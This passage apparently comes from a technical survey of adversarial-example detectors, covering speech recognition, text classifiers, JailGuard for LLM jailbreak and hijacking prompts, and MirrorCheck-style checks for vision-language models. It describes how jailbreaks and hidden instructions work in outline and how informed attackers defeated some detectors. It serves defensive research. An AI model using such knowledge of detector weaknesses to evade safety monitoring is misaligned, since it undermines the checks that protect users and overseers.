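The clean recording doesn't score zero, probably because the cut removed some of the sound or context that the recogniser needed for "rats". One wrong word raises the WER more in a short recording, and would have produced a WER of 33% if the first half had contained only three words. Counting characters instead of words reduces this effect, since "rats" and "raps" differ by one letter in 27.

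The WER gave AUCs of 0.936 and 0.930 on two collections of recordings. Yang and colleagues do not report a detection rate at a fixed FPR for these tests, and AUCs at this level are compatible with a wide range of detection rates at a 5% FPR.

An attacker who knew that the detector cut recordings in half lowered its AUC to 0.61. Yang and colleagues proposed cutting at a random point, which kept the AUC at about 0.87. But Hussain and colleagues report that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later fooled this detector every time with an attack that worked for several cutting points at once.

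### Text: replacing rare words with common ones

Many attacks on text classifiers swap words for synonyms, and the new words tend to be rarer. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues measured this on IMDb film reviews in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020). In one attack, the new words were typically about seven times rarer than the ones they replaced, even excluding words that never appeared in the training data.

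Their detector reverses the swap. For each rare word, it looks up synonyms in a dictionary and words that occur in similar contexts, then substitutes the most common candidate. The score is the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original label y:

score = p_y(original text) − p_y(altered text)

An attack changed "smart" and "sweet" in a positive review to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and the classifier labelled the result negative with 56.3% confidence. When the detector put the original words back, the classifier labelled the review positive with 99.9% confidence. Its confidence in "negative" had fallen by 56.2 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.56.

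The same procedure can make the classifier mislabel a clean review. In a music DVD review that said "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd", the detector replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", probably because the two words often appear in similar sentences. After this and several other swaps, the classifier's output changed from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative. The score was 0.50, almost as high as for the attack. In another clean review, the detector replaced the name of the skateboarder Tony Hawk with "kevin pitch".

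Images rarely have this problem, because a small change to a pixel leaves the picture looking the same. Text has no equally small change, since even a good synonym can be wrong in context, and the most common candidate replacement is often a general word with several meanings.

Mozes and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. They used the second attack in the table to decide which words count as rare. The results are for RoBERTa, a language model trained here to label reviews as positive or negative. SST-2 consists of short excerpts from film reviews.

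| Attack | IMDb, FPR 9.3% | SST-2, FPR 11.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Most damaging synonym for each chosen word | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| Genetic search | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| PWWS, which also ranks words by importance | 76.4% | 65.6% |

The detector does worse on SST-2 than on IMDb, despite flagging more clean texts. Its detection rates ranged from 34% to 90% on IMDb at a 1% FPR, and from 32% to 67% on SST-2 at a 5% FPR. SST-2 excerpts are short, so one bad substitution can change their meaning, while the longer IMDb reviews have other words to support the right label.

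An informed attacker could use only synonyms that are as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, this restriction made the attacks much less effective because it left fewer synonyms to choose from. It is not yet known whether the detector catches the attacks that still succeed.

### Prompts: comparing several responses

Large language models face jailbreaks, which get them to produce content they would normally refuse, and hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in the material that the model is processing. Many of these prompts are long, openly strange texts and not slight alterations of ordinary ones, so they are adversarial examples only in a loose sense. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the EPS-AD team), in *JailGuard*, argue that they are nonetheless fragile, because they depend on elaborate wording that small changes can disrupt. Their detector works as follows:

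1. Make eight altered copies of the prompt and get the model's response to each.
2. Turn each response into a vector and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
3. For each response, divide its eight similarities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Compute the KL divergence, the building block of MagNet's Jensen-Shannon divergence, between every two of these lists. Flag the prompt if any divergence reaches the threshold.

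The threshold for text is a divergence of 0.02, which a single odd response out of eight can exceed. Suppose seven responses are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.8 to each of them. The largest divergence is then 0.012, and the detector accepts the prompt. If the similarity is 0.7, the largest divergence is 0.031, and the detector flags the prompt.

If the model refuses all eight copies, the responses are nearly identical and the divergence is low. The detector flags these prompts anyway, on the assumption that the changes disabled an attack. It would also flag a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses.

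Zhang and colleagues report precision and recall on 4,000 attacks and 6,000 clean prompts, from which the FPRs follow. The model was GPT-3.5.

| Alteration | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| Inserting a marker, mostly in sentences with repeated words | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Deleting random characters | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| Translating into another language and back | 83.4% | 20.7% |
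| Replacing words with synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Mixture of punctuation, marker and translation | 86.1% | 13.8% |

Synonyms and translation cause the most false positives, for the same reason as in the film reviews. In one sample translation, "can't do something" became "can do something", and a model given the opposite instruction will give a different answer.

For prompts with images, a mixture of rotating the image, blurring it and reducing its colour levels caught 88.3% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 20.7%. Half of these attacks used faint noise, like the adversarial examples for image classifiers, and the other half put written instructions in the picture.

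These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and mixtures using 70% of the data, including attacks, then reported results on all of it.

### Why clean answers vary

An image classifier normally gives the same probabilities each time it is run on the same picture. A language model computes probabilities for the next word or word fragment and usually samples one at random according to those probabilities. Each sampled word or fragment affects everything that follows. The same prompt can therefore produce two different answers, with a nonzero distance between them, even before the detector has altered anything.

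Since the threshold is a quantile of the scores on clean inputs, this variation raises it, and the detector misses attacks whose responses differ no more than ordinary answers do. If the defender keeps the threshold low instead, false positives accumulate. For example, if each answer to a clean question has a 2% chance of taking an unusual direction, the chance that at least one of eight answers does so is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, even if the alterations have no effect.

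The amount of variation also depends on the request. Eight answers to "What is the capital of France?" should agree, but eight poems about the sea will differ. A threshold high enough to accept the poems would also accept a lot of variation caused by an attack on the factual question. Zhang and colleagues warn that weaker models would add to the problem, because their answers to complex prompts can be unpredictable.

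An operator could remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word, but a harmless alteration can still change an early word and, with it, the rest of the answer. Comparing the meanings of answers instead of their exact words helps with paraphrases. The operator could also run the unaltered prompt several times and measure how much more the answers vary after alteration, though this requires extra queries. With any of these methods, the operator has to calibrate the detector with the same sampling settings as the deployed model, because a threshold set without randomness would flag too many clean prompts once randomness is switched on.

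### Vision-language models: redrawing the image from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) generates a second image from a vision-language model's description of the input image, then compares the two. An image encoder such as CLIP converts both images into vectors, and the detector flags the input if their cosine similarity falls below a threshold. If an attack has made the model describe a cat as a bus, the generator produces a picture of a bus, and the similarity should be low.

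Here both the caption and the generated image can vary. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and the generator has to fill in the rest. In one test, similarities averaged 0.72 for clean images (range 0.24 to 0.93) and 0.41 for attacked images (range 0.12 to 0.87), so no threshold could separate the two groups completely.

The table shows results for one encoder against an attack that steers the caption towards a chosen text.

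| Model under attack | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 91.7% | 8.5% |
| BLIP | 90.5% | 9.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 88.2% | 11.9% |
| Img2Prompt | 84.1% | 16.0% |

In every row, the FPR is almost equal to the share of missed attacks. The thresholds therefore seem to be set where the two error rates are equal, although Fares and colleagues say they chose the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the FPR. Either rule requires adversarial examples, so the defender can't set this threshold from clean images alone.

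The choice of encoder matters a lot. With another version of CLIP, the detector caught only 36.8% of attacks on UniDiffuser while flagging 63.6% of clean images. The attacker had probably used the same encoder to make the adversarial images. When such an attack disguises a cat as a bus, that encoder produces very similar embeddings for the altered cat and the drawing of a bus. Averaging over five encoders brought the detection rate back up to 87% at an FPR of 13%.

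Fares and colleagues also adapted feature squeezing by comparing the captions of the original and squeezed images. Its accuracy was only 51% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. This may be partly because captions of the same clean image vary. Their own detector reached 79% to 98% on most models. On MiniGPT-4 it reached only 66%, compared with 85% for an adapted version of JailGuard.

To make informed attacks harder, a second version picks the generator and encoders at random and adds noise to the encoders' weights. With seven or more encoders, its accuracy against an informed attack was above 98%. But that test used only ten image-target pairs and 100 attack steps, which is very few for an attack that has to work through a captioner, a generator and several encoders at once. The detector is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with a slightly less accurate setting.

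Newer detectors omit the drawing step. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how strongly an image matches many general text prompts in CLIP-style models. They compare this profile with those of clean images and check whether it stays stable under weak transformations. A small trained classifier makes the final decision, so the method may need attack data, which a simple threshold on clean scores would not require.

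*VALD* (2026) needs no training. It first uses a quick check to let most clean images through, then compares the model's responses to several transformed versions of each remaining image. Accepting more images at the first stage saves time but lets more attacks through. The second stage depends on the model's errors differing between versions. In one example, most of the responses to the transformed versions included a third motorcycle that wasn't there, and so did the final caption.
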